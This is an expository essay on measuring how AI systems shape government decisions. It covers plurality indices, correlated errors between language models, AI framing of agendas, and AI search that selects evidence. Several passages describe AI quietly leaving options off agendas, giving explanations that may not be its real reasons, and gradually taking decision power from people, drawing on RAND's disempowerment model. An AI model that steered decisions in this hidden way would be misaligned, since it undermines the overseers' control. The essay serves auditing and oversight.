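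Finally, the FCC had drawn its limits inconsistently. In towns with five television stations, it allowed a combination that raised the index by 393 points but banned one that raised it by 376.

One judge dissented, noting that the FCC had called the index a tool to inform its judgment and could refine the survey at the next review. The majority replied that the FCC had pointed to nothing else that shaped the limits. Both positions make sense for a ministry, where a rough index may be good enough to show that a briefing office has become more dependent on one source since last year, but too rough to decide which briefings are lawful. In its 2015 response to Ofcom, the Media Reform Coalition, a British campaign group, suggested a middle course in which crossing a clear threshold triggers safeguards instead of a ban. In a ministry, if the effective number fell below 2, the office might have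 to telephone somebody outside the usual chain before the minister decides.

### Who wrote the news and who delivered it

Ofcom's main measure, the "share of references" it first proposed in 2010, avoids the assumption of equal shares by asking people what they use. Survey respondents list their news sources and how often they use each one, and every use counts as one reference. A provider's share is its references divided by the total for all providers. Ofcom used the measure in 2020, when the owner of the Daily Mail was buying the *i* newspaper, and calculated that the owner's share would rise from 3.57% to 3.63%. According to Ofcom's *Measuring media plurality*, the regulator concluded that the increase was too small to reduce plurality meaningfully.

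A provider's share of references is the same whether or not its users have other sources. Ofcom therefore developed a "share of attention", based on work by the economist Andrea Prat, which calculates shares for each person before averaging them. In Ofcom's example, one person uses the BBC and ITV once a week each, and another uses only ITV, once a week. ITV has two of the three references, or 67%. But it has half of the first person's attention and all of the second's, so its share of attention is 75%.

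This calculation would carry over well to a cabinet. Suppose one minister reads an AI summary and an adviser's memo, and a colleague reads only the AI summary. The summary accounts for two of the three readings (67%), but for 75% of the attention if each minister counts equally and divides their attention evenly among their sources. The calculation also identifies the colleague who has no other source, whom an average across the whole government would hide.

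Both measures are hard to apply when one organisation writes the news and another delivers it. A respondent who reads a BBC article on Apple News may credit the BBC, Apple or both. Crediting Apple understates the BBC's importance, crediting the BBC understates Apple's influence over what people find, and crediting both counts one article twice. People often don't know whom to credit. Ofcom cites Reuters Institute research in which fewer than half of online users could remember which brand had produced a story they had reached through search or social media.

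Television had a version of this problem long before Apple News. ITN makes the news programmes for both ITV and Channel 4, so a viewer who switches between them still gets news from the same newsroom. Ofcom calls supplying news to broadcasters "wholesale news provision" and has defended a rule about who may supply ITV's channel, arguing that it protects plurality at the wholesale level.

Ofcom considered replacing a single question about online news with two, asking whose content people read and which services they use to reach it. Its *News Report 2026* (2026) uses "source" only for organisations that create news stories, wherever people come across them. It reports that 73% of British adults get news through intermediaries such as search engines and social media, including 21% who use AI tools, and 57% go directly to publishers' websites and apps. Only 5% rely exclusively on online intermediaries.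 These figures come from 3,718 online and 1,679 face-to-face interviews and depend on people's memories.

The first two rows of the water table differ because the 3.57 describes who produced the information and the 1.92 describes who delivered it. A ministry should publish both, since a fall in the first would mean that the minister was hearing about fewer things, and a fall in the second would mean that fewer deliverers were choosing and wording what the minister heard.

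Apple News decides which BBC article appears on the screen, but the article keeps the BBC's words and name. An AI summariser rewrites the technician's report and may merge it with the hospital's figures. The minister may then be unable to tell who produced a given sentence, and so unable to answer Ofcom's pair of questions.

### The systems behind an answer

Dragomir attempts to extend media-ownership research to this situation with a framework that divides the infrastructure behind automated answers into five layers. Training data is the material a system learned from, including what publishers have licensed. Models are the trained systems themselves, and compute is the chips and data centres that run them. Interfaces are the search pages and assistants that people use. Alignment covers the training and rules that shape what a system will say, refuse or treat as authoritative. In Dragomir's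 view, training data, interfaces and alignment affect pluralism directly, while models and compute set the conditions in which the other layers operate.

The framework also sorts evidence by how easily a regulator can get it. Tier 1 is observable from outside and includes which sources an assistant cites and which publishers have blocked its crawlers. Tier 2 is partly observable and includes partnerships between companies, dependence on particular models and cloud providers, and public procurement. Tier 3 is mostly hidden and includes full training datasets, internal alignment work and confidential contracts. Dragomir advises regulators to act on Tier 1 evidence now and build up legal rights to the rest.

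A ministry is in a better position than a media regulator because it signs its own contracts. It can require the supplier to disclose which model runs inside its summariser and when that model is replaced. This makes some of Tier 2 achievable, though the training data would probably remain undisclosed.

Dragomir's most practical proposal is a source-visibility audit. Auditors regularly ask the main AI interfaces a fixed set of questions, in each national language, about subjects such as elections, courts and public health. For every answer, they record whether it cites sources, what kind they are, whether any are local and whether the links work. Auditors look for patterns and do not certify each answer as true. For example, it would be a warning sign if an interface constantly cited government pages on contested questions, or cited English sources when asked in another language.

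Accuracy tests would miss such patterns. Dragomir gives the example of a system that correctly summarises what parliament passed yesterday but cites only a government press release, so the reader gets nothing from independent reporters, the opposition or outside experts. A ministry could run the audit on its own search tool each month and calculate the effective number of cited sources. This would miss documents that the system retrieved but did not cite.

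Dragomir based the framework on documents, earlier research and interviews with sixteen regulatory experts. Dragomir also sketched how seven countries could collect the data, but has not yet collected any.

### What AI search does to variety

For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) took 11,372 English-language queries from sets of real user searches. In autumn 2024 they ran them on Google in the seven countries that then had AI Overviews, Google's AI-written answers. In 2025 they ran the same queries in those countries and in 236 more countries and territories. The searches produced about 2.8 million sets of results. Because the queries stayed the same, any change in the results over time came from Google and not from what people typed.

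AI answers appeared in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. In the United States, the share of queries that produced one rose from 42% to 67%. Pew found a share of only 18% in Americans' own browsing in March 2025, and the mix of queries probably explains part of the difference. Two-thirds of the test queries were questions, which produced AI answers 60% of the time worldwide. Ordinary users often search for a particular website, and those searches produced AI answers only 12% of the time.

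To measure variety, Aral and colleagues converted each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For ordinary results, a piece was the snippet shown under each link on the first page. For an AI answer, it was a single sentence or bullet point. They then averaged the distance between all pairs of the *n* pieces:

variety = (1/*n*) Σⱼ (1/(*n* − 1)) Σₖ≠ⱼ [1 − cos(*e*ⱼ, *e*ₖ)],

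where *e*ⱼ is the embedding of piece *j* and the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. This is Stirling's index with equal shares and both exponents at 1, multiplied by *n*/(*n* − 1).

AI answers had less variety than ordinary results in every category of query. This fits the idea that AI search gives people one voice in place of many, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Sentences in a single answer have to follow from one another, whereas search snippets come from pages written independently. A librarian's one-paragraph answer would probably have little variety too. A fairer test would compare the AI answer with a human summary of the same pages, to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of summarising.

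The evidence about which websites each kind of search links to avoids that problem. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers linked more often than ordinary results to the thousand most-visited sites and less often to smaller ones. But their figures for the least-visited sites point slightly the other way. About 23.3% of the domains that AI answers cited were missing from a list of the top million, against 21.2% for ordinary results. The two findings may differ because the main calculation averages over queries that returned both kinds of result. The shift towards the biggest sites looks solid, but the shift away from the smallest is less certain.

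Some AI answers show no references, so an index calculated from citations would have to leave them out. Only 50% of answers to queries about Covid showed references, compared with 92% of answers to other queries. The Covid answers left out might well be the ones that most needed checking.

### Do two AI models count as two sources?

A ministry that worries about its summariser might buy another from a different company. Suppose the new one summarises the same reports in six statements, two each about the laboratory, the hospital and the complaints. The minister now has sixteen statements in three documents, with shares of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The effective number of documents rises from 1.92 to 2.91, but the effective number of observations falls from 3.57 to 3.37. This is because the new summary adds no new evidence and omits the site visit, so the inspector's single statement is now one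 of sixteen instead of one of ten.

A second opinion can still catch mistakes if the models make different ones, but supplier names don't reliably show whether they will. Dragomir notes that a few models may underlie many products. Microsoft, for example, keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 under the April 2026 revision of their partnership, so a ministry that bought one assistant from each company could get the same model twice.

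Even models from different companies make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match only a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

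*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) offers further evidence, using a new measure of similarity that allows for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right. By that measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If the trend has continued, the best systems of late 2026 would be worse checks on one another than the weaker systems in these tests were.

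There are two reasons for caution in applying the evidence on shared model errors to briefings. Some of these "errors" may be correct answers that were marked wrong because the answer key was faulty, and good models would all give them. Most of the evidence also comes from multiple-choice questions, where a model can err only by picking a wrong option. Summaries typically fail by leaving something out, and two models might agree more or less about what to omit than they do about wrong answers.

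Statisticians have a formula for how much a correlated opinion is worth. If *n* equally reliable opinions have errors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, averaging them is as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Stirling's index gives exactly the same effective number if the shares are equal and the distance between any two sources is 1 − *ρ*. So the distances need not be guesses, at least for AI models. With a correlation of 0.5, two models are worth 1.33 independent ones and five are worth 1.67. However many the ministry buys, it will never reach 2.

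A ministry could measure the correlation between two models' errors by having both summarise, say, 200 old reports for which it now knows the facts, and recording which summaries contain a serious error. Suppose each model gets 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both fail on about 2 of the 200 reports. If they both fail on 10, the correlation is 0.44, and the two models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Two human advisers should take the same test before anyone assumes they would do better, since Knight and Leveson's programmers also made errors in common.

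### Many sources, one origin

The main objection to all these indices is that they take the list of sources as given. Ten newspapers that print one agency's story count as ten sources. Aral and colleagues propose requiring AI answers on public health and similar subjects to show a minimum number of diverse links. Ten websites that had each rewritten the same press release might well satisfy that rule, and better repackaging would raise the score. Repackaging with AI takes almost no effort, so a high count of documents is weaker evidence of independence than when a person had to write each one.

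The best reply is to calculate the index where information originates rather than where it is delivered. In the Iraqi case, an analyst who counted each report as a source would have found about 103: almost 100 reports from Curveball and one each from three other people. Grouping the reports by the person who made the claim gives an effective number of 1.06, which would have been a clear warning even to an analyst with no reason to doubt Curveball. Where sources are only partly dependent, like the hospital admissions and the complaints, Stirling's distances can represent the partial dependence without treating them as a single source.

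This depends on good provenance records, which many offices lack, and some shared causes of error, such as the flushed pipes, may never be recorded. Such gaps make the index too high. Merging two sources always increases the sum of squares, because (*p* + *q*)² is larger than *p*² + *q*², so every hidden link that an auditor discovers lowers the effective number. As long as the auditor has not merged sources that are really separate, the true number is no higher than the published one. An office that scores 1.2 therefore has a problem even if its records are incomplete, but a score of 6 may be that high only because the office did not trace its sources far enough upstream.

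## What if an AI system framed the question?

Counts of statements, routes and sources measure the information that goes into answering a question, but not who chose the question. Suppose the ministry switches off its summariser, and the minister hears about the water directly from the technician, the hospital director, the inspector and a clerk who has read a sample of the complaints. Each makes three statements, and no AI system has handled any of them. The mediation share is zero, there are four independent AI-free paths, and the effective number of sources is 4, which are the best possible scores with four informants.

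But an AI assistant drafted the meeting's agenda, and the only item is "Should the notice cover the eastern district?" The four people answer honestly. The minister can say yes or no, and the treatment plant keeps running either way, because shutting it down is not on the agenda.

Framing counts as AI mediation, so an auditor could list the question as a thirteenth decision input, which would make the AI share 1 of 13, or about 8%. That is still very low relative to the AI's influence, since its one input removed an option and the twelve human inputs only helped the minister choose among those left.

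### Issues that never come up

Political scientists faced the same measurement problem in the 1960s. Some had studied power in American cities by recording who won contested decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected, in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), that people also exercise power by keeping awkward issues off the agenda. They describe a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits through the meeting in silence, so the minutes would show no dispute and no loser.

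Critics replied that nobody can observe an issue that never came up. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) partly solved this problem by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949. Gary, where a single company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, didn't adopt them until 1962. Crenson could see that the issue was missing in Gary because it had come up next door. Two towns differ in many ways, so the comparison can't prove that the company's power caused the delay. But researchers can use the same approach to find what an AI system's question left out, by comparing it with the questions people ask when somebody else does the framing.

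Wording can change a decision even if the decision-maker sees every option. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, and that programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

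| Wording | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 22% | 78% |

Changing the wording moved the majority from one programme to the other, although the expected number of survivors is 200 in all four descriptions. Some psychologists think the students were less irrational than this suggests, because "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200". The effect is real but probably smaller than first reported. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment in 36 samples for *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) and found an effect about half the original size.

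A provenance record would not help here, because every number in both versions is accurate and traceable to the same epidemiologist.

### RAND's model of who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, treat control of the agenda as one of three ways AI could take decisions away from humans. Both work at the American research organisation RAND, and they study the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues called gradual disempowerment. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision.

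The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a concept *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* credits to the economist Kenneth Arrow. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. In a cabinet of five that decides by majority, each of the ten possible groups of three ministers is a minimal decisive coalition.

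Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also name three pathways. Human disenfranchisement removes people from decisions. AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide.

The figures below come from simple counting in the invented cabinet example, not from RAND. Giving software a cabinet vote is far-fetched, but an agency could easily require a favorable automated risk score before it pays a grant, which has much the same effect.

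| Change to a cabinet of five | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions that include AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Two ministers lose their votes | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Two AI systems gain votes | 35 | 4 | 30 |
| An AI system drafts the options | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The last row is identical to the first. Counted this way, the metrics change when ministers are lost or AI voters are added, but not when an AI system does the drafting, so agenda control needs separate treatment. Social choice theory usually starts with the options already settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow's problem arises only once the alternatives and the people are fixed.

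An auditor could make the metrics reflect the AI system's framing by asking who is decisive for a particular option. If the AI drafter can keep the plant's closure off the list, then choosing closure takes three ministers and the drafter. All ten minimal coalitions now have four members, one of which is an AI system. This slightly overstates the drafter's power, since any minister who thinks of the plant can raise it.

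Agenda control can also work without leaving out any options. The encyclopedia's standard example has three voters whose rankings form a cycle. In the water case, suppose one minister ranks the options as notice, closure, waiting for more tests; another as closure, waiting, notice; and the third as waiting, notice, closure. Different majorities then prefer the notice to closure, closure to waiting, and waiting to the notice. If the ministers vote on two options at a time and vote sincerely, the option held back for the final vote always wins. An AI system that only set the order of the votes could therefore decide the outcome, even though humans cast every vote.

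Moon and Boudreaux also say that the loss of human agency might be irreversible once a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That test is too broad on its own. A cabinet that requires unanimity has exactly one minimal coalition, made up of all its members, but its ministers have not lost control to a machine. The test also needs a condition on who or what is in the coalition.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions, regular monitoring, and checks on whether an organisation could return a decision to people if it had to. The water cabinet would pass any test of human presence, since all five of its members are ministers. The cabinet would instead need the benchmarks they also call for, which would measure whether AI systems shape which alternatives reach decision-makers.

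In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three pathways, because people don't know about the options that AI excluded. Boudreaux also suggests watching how often humans override AI recommendations. That would be a useful indicator for the other two pathways, but it could be badly misleading for agenda control. A minister who rejected the assistant's advice on the eastern district every time would appear fully independent by this measure, but would still never have considered the plant.

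### AI at work before the analysis begins

A professor at the National Intelligence University, which educates American intelligence staff, made a related argument in the CIA's journal in June 2026. Earlier technology, such as new sensors and faster computers, mostly changed what went into an analysis, while people still framed the problem and reasoned about it. Generative AI, the professor argued, affects how analysts set up a problem and which approaches they consider, before they have reached any conclusion that a reviewer could check. Human colleagues influence each other in the same way, but a model can do so at every stage, consistently and for many analysts at once.

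The professor recommends that intelligence products mark which contributions came from AI and describe the prompts behind them. The 2024 citation standard already calls for the prompt when analysts cite a language model as a source. The new proposal would also cover a model that suggested the question but wasn't cited. The article contains no measurements or worked cases, so it gives a reason to look for AI framing but doesn't show how common it is.

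As well as the user's prompts, the record has to include the chatbot's system prompt, or at least the version in force that day. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and the user normally doesn't see. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) shows how xAI changed the instructions for its Ask Grok feature several times within one week, and points out that users can't see such changes. If the ministry's supplier had told the assistant to keep agendas short and uncontroversial, nobody could tell from the adviser's prompt ("draft an agenda on the water problem").

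A user's prompt may also have begun as the model's idea. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed some 825,000 ChatGPT exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026, donated by 300 people. Users followed a direction that ChatGPT had proposed in 18.3% of exchanges and ignored or rejected one in 24.6%. In the rest, ChatGPT proposed nothing. So when ChatGPT made a suggestion, users followed it about 43% of the time. The share of conversations with at least one accepted suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

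Many of those suggestions were presumably harmless, and some users would have asked for the same thing anyway. Conversations also became longer, which gave users more chances to accept at least one suggestion. A language model did the labelling and will have made some mistakes. But the study shows a practical problem with logging only human prompts. If ChatGPT offers to draft an agenda about the eastern district and the adviser types "yes please", the log will contain the adviser's reply but not the offer.

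### Do AI suggestions change what people ask and write?

The best evidence on writing comes from *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026). They reanalysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment in which people wrote a short essay on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused for about two seconds. The experimenters had instructed the assistant to favour social media for one group and criticise it for another. Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and essays into twenty topics to see whether the topics the assistant raised turned up in the essays.

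In a study by Bhat and colleagues, seeing at least one suggestion from an AI assistant on a topic multiplied the odds that a writer's essay covered it by 3.97. If a fifth of writers would have covered the topic anyway, that would raise the share to about half. When the researchers counted only the text that writers typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high, which would raise a fifth to 29%. Text analysis of the kind used to estimate AI use would probably classify that typed text as human.

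These ratios somewhat exaggerate the assistant's effect, because it based its suggestions on what the person had already written. Somebody who had started on cyberbullying would get suggestions about cyberbullying. Bhat and colleagues say that their work is not strictly causal. The comparison between the groups is stronger evidence, because the experimenters chose the slant of each person's assistant. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. Both groups also covered a narrower range of topics.

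Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 other people who had just written with a similar assistant, replaying each person's session to prompt their memory. Most felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. However, the writers had no say over which ideas they were shown. One said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the suggestions. Two who disliked the views in the suggestions argued against them, so they still wrote about the topics the suggestions raised. Bhat and colleagues compare this to an old finding that newspapers influence which topics readers think about more than they influence readers' opinions.

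A ministry's assistant is unlikely to be instructed to take sides, and the experiment deliberately used a strong bias, so an ordinary assistant may have a much smaller effect. But GPT-3 is several generations old, and participants accepted its suggestions partly because they admired the prose, so a newer model may have more influence.

There is less evidence about the questions people ask. In *The Power of Framing* (Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger, 2025), 600 Americans searched for news six times in a row. After each search, they saw three headlines, picked one and typed a new search. Each of five groups saw mainly one type of headline, such as those emphasising conflict or political strategy, and a control group saw the top three results. The headlines came from news outlets, and an AI model only sorted them by type.

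Poudel and colleagues attribute about 65% of the direction of the next search to the person's previous search and 35% to the headline. The 35% probably overstates the headline's influence, because people choose headlines on subjects that already interest them. The real headlines were only 0.036 closer in meaning to the next search than randomly shuffled headlines were, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Conflict and strategy headlines did make people's next searches stray further from the headline they had picked. A headline's influence faded over the following rounds, so a single loaded headline is unlikely to redirect a long investigation. An agenda item is different, because it stays in front of everybody until the meeting ends.

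AI can also widen the questions people ask. *MetaCues* (2026) tested an AI search tool that shows users cues to think critically about their search. Among 146 participants, those who saw the cues asked more varied questions about music than the others, with an average divergence of 0.34 against 0.28. The difference is modest (0.40 standard deviations) and barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), and the study tested many outcomes. In interviews for *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025), several of the 20 users who saw similar cues said the cues had led them to ask follow-up questions. In a small case of AI reframing a question, one of the 20 wanted the positive and negative effects of AI in education and noticed that the tool had listed effects without sorting them.

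Cues of this kind still direct the decision-maker's attention. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people saw AI-generated questions while making decisions with AI advice. The paper suggests that the questions may have simplified the task by guiding users towards key considerations. This helps if the considerations are the right ones. An assistant that asked the minister whether elderly residents of the eastern district had enough bottled water would prompt the minister to think carefully, but only about that district.

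### A register of who proposed each question

No measure of AI framing is in general use, but an office could build some from familiar tools. The simplest is a register of every question put to the minister, recording who or what first proposed it, when, and what happened to the alternatives. This would extend the recommendation in the CIA's journal from AI-written text to the questions themselves. Existing source rules do not cover the questions, as ICD 206 requires endnotes for judgments but not for the question the analyst set out to answer.

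If AI first proposed 60 of a year's 200 agenda items, the office could report a share of 30%. In the water case, the register would show that the assistant raised the eastern district question, which none of the earlier measures showed. It would not reveal the missing option unless it also listed dropped proposals. If the inspector had told the adviser by phone that the plant should close, an entry for that call would show that a human proposed closure and that the option disappeared when the assistant wrote the agenda.

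The weakness of such a register is that people may not know where a question came from. The writers in Bhat and colleagues' study felt that they were in charge of their essays, and many would probably have entered their own names in good faith. The office can use timestamps to check whether a question appeared in the assistant's log before it appeared in anybody's notes, but not if the adviser used a public chatbot at home. If the office publishes the figure as a target, staff will also claim to have proposed nearly every question themselves.

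### Questions written before anyone consults AI

A better test is to ask people to write down the question and the options before they open the assistant. Boudreaux does something similar in private, writing down ideas before asking a model anything, for fear of accepting whatever it offers. An office could measure the assistant's influence by comparing the lists from before and after people use it.

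Suppose the adviser lists four options: a notice for the whole city, a notice for the eastern district, closing the plant, and flushing the pipes. The assistant then drafts an agenda with three: the two notices and a delivery of bottled water. The agenda omits two of the adviser's options and adds a new one. Two of the five distinct options appear on both lists, an overlap of 40%. Which options were lost matters more than the percentage, because one of them was closing the plant.

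Psychologists use the same design to measure AI's effect on judgments. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the cases where the system's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% of those where it matched. If participants had seen the system's answer first, the researchers could not have told when they had reached the same answer independently.

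Options may also be dropped for good reasons, such as the adviser learning that closing the plant would leave the hospitals without water. The comparison therefore needs a control group of decisions in which a human drafts the agenda from the same kind of list. If AI-drafted agendas drop 50% of the original options and human-drafted ones drop 30%, the assistant accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points. An office would need roughly 90 options in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably, and more in practice because options in the same paper tend to be kept or dropped together. A busy ministry might collect that many in a few months.

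The method will become less reliable the longer advisers work with AI. An adviser who has drafted agendas with AI for three years may have learned to think of the options it usually offers, so even a list written "before AI" would reflect its influence. The overlap would then rise each year, making AI's influence appear to fall. Lists from before the office adopted the assistant would be a cleaner baseline, so it makes sense to collect them early.

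### The same evidence under several questions

An office can also test how much framing matters by giving different people the same evidence but different questions. Survey researchers do this routinely, and the disease problem is the classic example. An office could have forty officials read the same water file, then ask half of them "Should the notice cover the eastern district?" and the other half "What should the ministry do about the contamination?" If nobody in the first group mentions closing the plant and seven of the twenty in the second group recommend it, the wording of the first question has suppressed an option that about a third of well-informed people would choose.

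Unlike the other two methods, this experiment measures whether a framing changes the decision. But it doesn't identify who framed the question, and a question framed by a human could do equally badly, so the office also needs the register. The experiment is too slow for an emergency, and the same minister can't judge both versions, because reading the first would affect their response to the second. It is best suited to a yearly exercise on old cases.

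Asking the assistant to write the alternative questions would be convenient but might defeat their purpose. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, warns that adding contributors does not necessarily add independence, because different systems can inherit the same framing. If the assistant reads its own agenda before proposing five other wordings, all five may be about the eastern district. At least one version should come from a person who has seen the evidence but not the agenda.

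### Staff have always done this

Civil servants framed questions for ministers long before AI assistants existed, and some were very good at steering a minister by choosing which options to list. Bachrach and Baratz, too, were writing about people. Hill accepts that analysts and professional advisers have long helped to form judgments that an executive then authorises, and that this separation is not unique to AI. In Hill's view, though, AI can change the volume and speed of contributions, how they are recombined, and how easily somebody can produce an explanation that looks complete.

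Hill's theory also suggests how a framing can become fixed without anyone intending it. In what Hill calls qualification attrition, assumptions and doubts drop out as an analysis passes from one stage to the next. The assistant's first draft might have read "Assuming the plant stays open, should the notice cover the eastern district?" If an adviser cuts the opening words to save space, later readers can't see the assumption. Human staff trim sentences too, so every office has reason to record its assumptions, especially where AI produces and condenses papers faster than anyone can compare the versions.

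A minister can ask a human adviser why the plant isn't on the agenda, and an adviser who left it out on purpose at least risks embarrassment. An AI assistant will also give a reason when asked, but that may not be why it left the plant out. And if many ministries use the same assistant, it could leave the same option off all their agendas.

The comparison could still favour AI. An adviser who is friends with the head of the water company might never suggest closing the plant, while a chatbot asked for every possible response to contaminated water would very likely include it. An office should apply the register and the before-and-after lists to its human drafters too, and judge the assistant against what those drafters leave out.

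## What if an AI system chose the evidence?

Suppose people write every question and every document, and an AI system only picks what the minister reads. The ministry has 400 documents about the town's water, and an AI search tool puts twelve of them in the minister's folder. All twelve are accurate, and ten suggest that the water is safe. About half of the other 388 suggest that it isn't.

An AI-text detector would correctly find no AI writing in the folder. The any-step rule would count all twelve documents, because AI selected each one, but it would give the same 100% for a folder that reflected the files fairly. A trace would lead from each document back to the inspector or laboratory behind it, but not to the other 388 documents. American intelligence endnotes have the same gap, because ICD 206 does not require analysts to list material they searched but left out.

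In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of selection can distort an answer. They studied deep research agents, AI systems that run a series of searches and then write a report with citations. What an agent reads early affects what it searches for next, which results it opens and when it stops, so it may never reach the opposing evidence. The researchers gave a publicly available agent 36 tasks, each with a claim and a fixed pool of documents scored from −1 (against the claim) to 1 (for it). The search results listed supporting documents first in some runs and opposing documents first in others.

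After the agent had read two documents, their average score differed from the average of the whole pool by 0.57. Reversing the order of the results moved the agent's average by 0.58, although the pool had not changed. In 49% of runs, the documents it read pointed in a different direction from the pool as a whole. These searches were very short, and the rankings were deliberately lopsided. In a separate test on medical questions, agents ran four rounds of searching, and the average error was 0.17.

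Xiao and colleagues also propose a correction that predicts the score of every document in the pool, then adjusts the result using the documents the agent read and the probability that it would pick each one. This cut the error from 0.57 to 0.23. But the prediction alone, which didn't use what the agent had read, cut it to 0.24, so nearly all of the improvement came from looking at the whole pool. The correction also needs a log of the selection probabilities, which a ministry might not get from a commercial search tool.

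### Inferring bad news from silence

Economists have a more optimistic theory, in which a sceptical reader can work out what a sender is hiding. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that buyers will expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

Suppose water companies have purity scores from 1 to 10, all equally likely. A company can prove its score or keep quiet, but it can't lie. If the minister assumes that a silent company is average (5.5), every company with a 6 or better will publish. The silent companies then have scores from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so those with a 4 or 5 publish too. That leaves scores from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so the 3s publish, and then the 2s. Only companies with a 1 stay silent, so the minister can work out every company's score.

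This argument fails if the minister isn't sure that a company has a score at all. Some companies may never have tested their water, and those with bad results can hide among them. Employers have the same difficulty with job applicants who supply no references, because some have bad ones and others have never had a job. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) shows that a reader becomes more sceptical when they expect the sender to hold more evidence. The argument also fails if publishing is expensive, since companies with middling scores may then decide not to publish. The minister also has to know what the sender wants to be able to tell which news counts as bad.

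An AI search tool meets few of these conditions. The minister doesn't know whether the files contain a report on chemical pollution, so its absence from the folder proves little. Nor does anyone know whether the tool favours, say, recent, long or reassuring documents. The ministry could easily restore one condition by printing on the folder how many documents the tool searched and how many it left out on each subject. A minister who sees that the folder contains 3 of the 61 documents on illness has a reason to ask for the other 58.

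### A prosecutor who picks the investigation

Even a reader who receives every result can be misled on average if somebody else chose what to investigate. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must by law report the full outcome.

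The judge acquits everybody if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always reveals the truth. Out of 100 defendants, the best investigation for the prosecutor points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A defendant with that result is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
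|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Always reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Chosen by the prosecutor | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and reasons perfectly, but still convicts 60% of defendants. The last column, which follows from simple arithmetic, shows that the judge makes no more correct decisions than with no evidence. Publishing a search tool's selection rule may therefore not be enough to protect a minister who has to rely on what the tool selects.

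The example depends on the prosecutor knowing how much evidence the judge needs and on the judge being unable to order another investigation, though real judges and ministers often can. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor cannot hide or distort a result, so Milgrom's sceptical reader would have no withheld results to interpret.

An AI system that schedules water sampling makes the same kind of choice as the prosecutor. If it mostly sends technicians to pumping stations, where the chlorine is freshest, they will honestly report reassuring results. A system designed to minimise driving time might produce the same schedule without any motive to mislead. The minister's best defence is to order some tests at places the system didn't choose.

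### Applicants whom nobody sees

An AI system that selects the evidence can also limit a decision that people otherwise make themselves. In the most deeply integrated version of the hiring tool that Brännström and colleagues modelled, people still interview the top-ranked candidates and choose whom to hire, but nobody sees the applicants below the cut-off.

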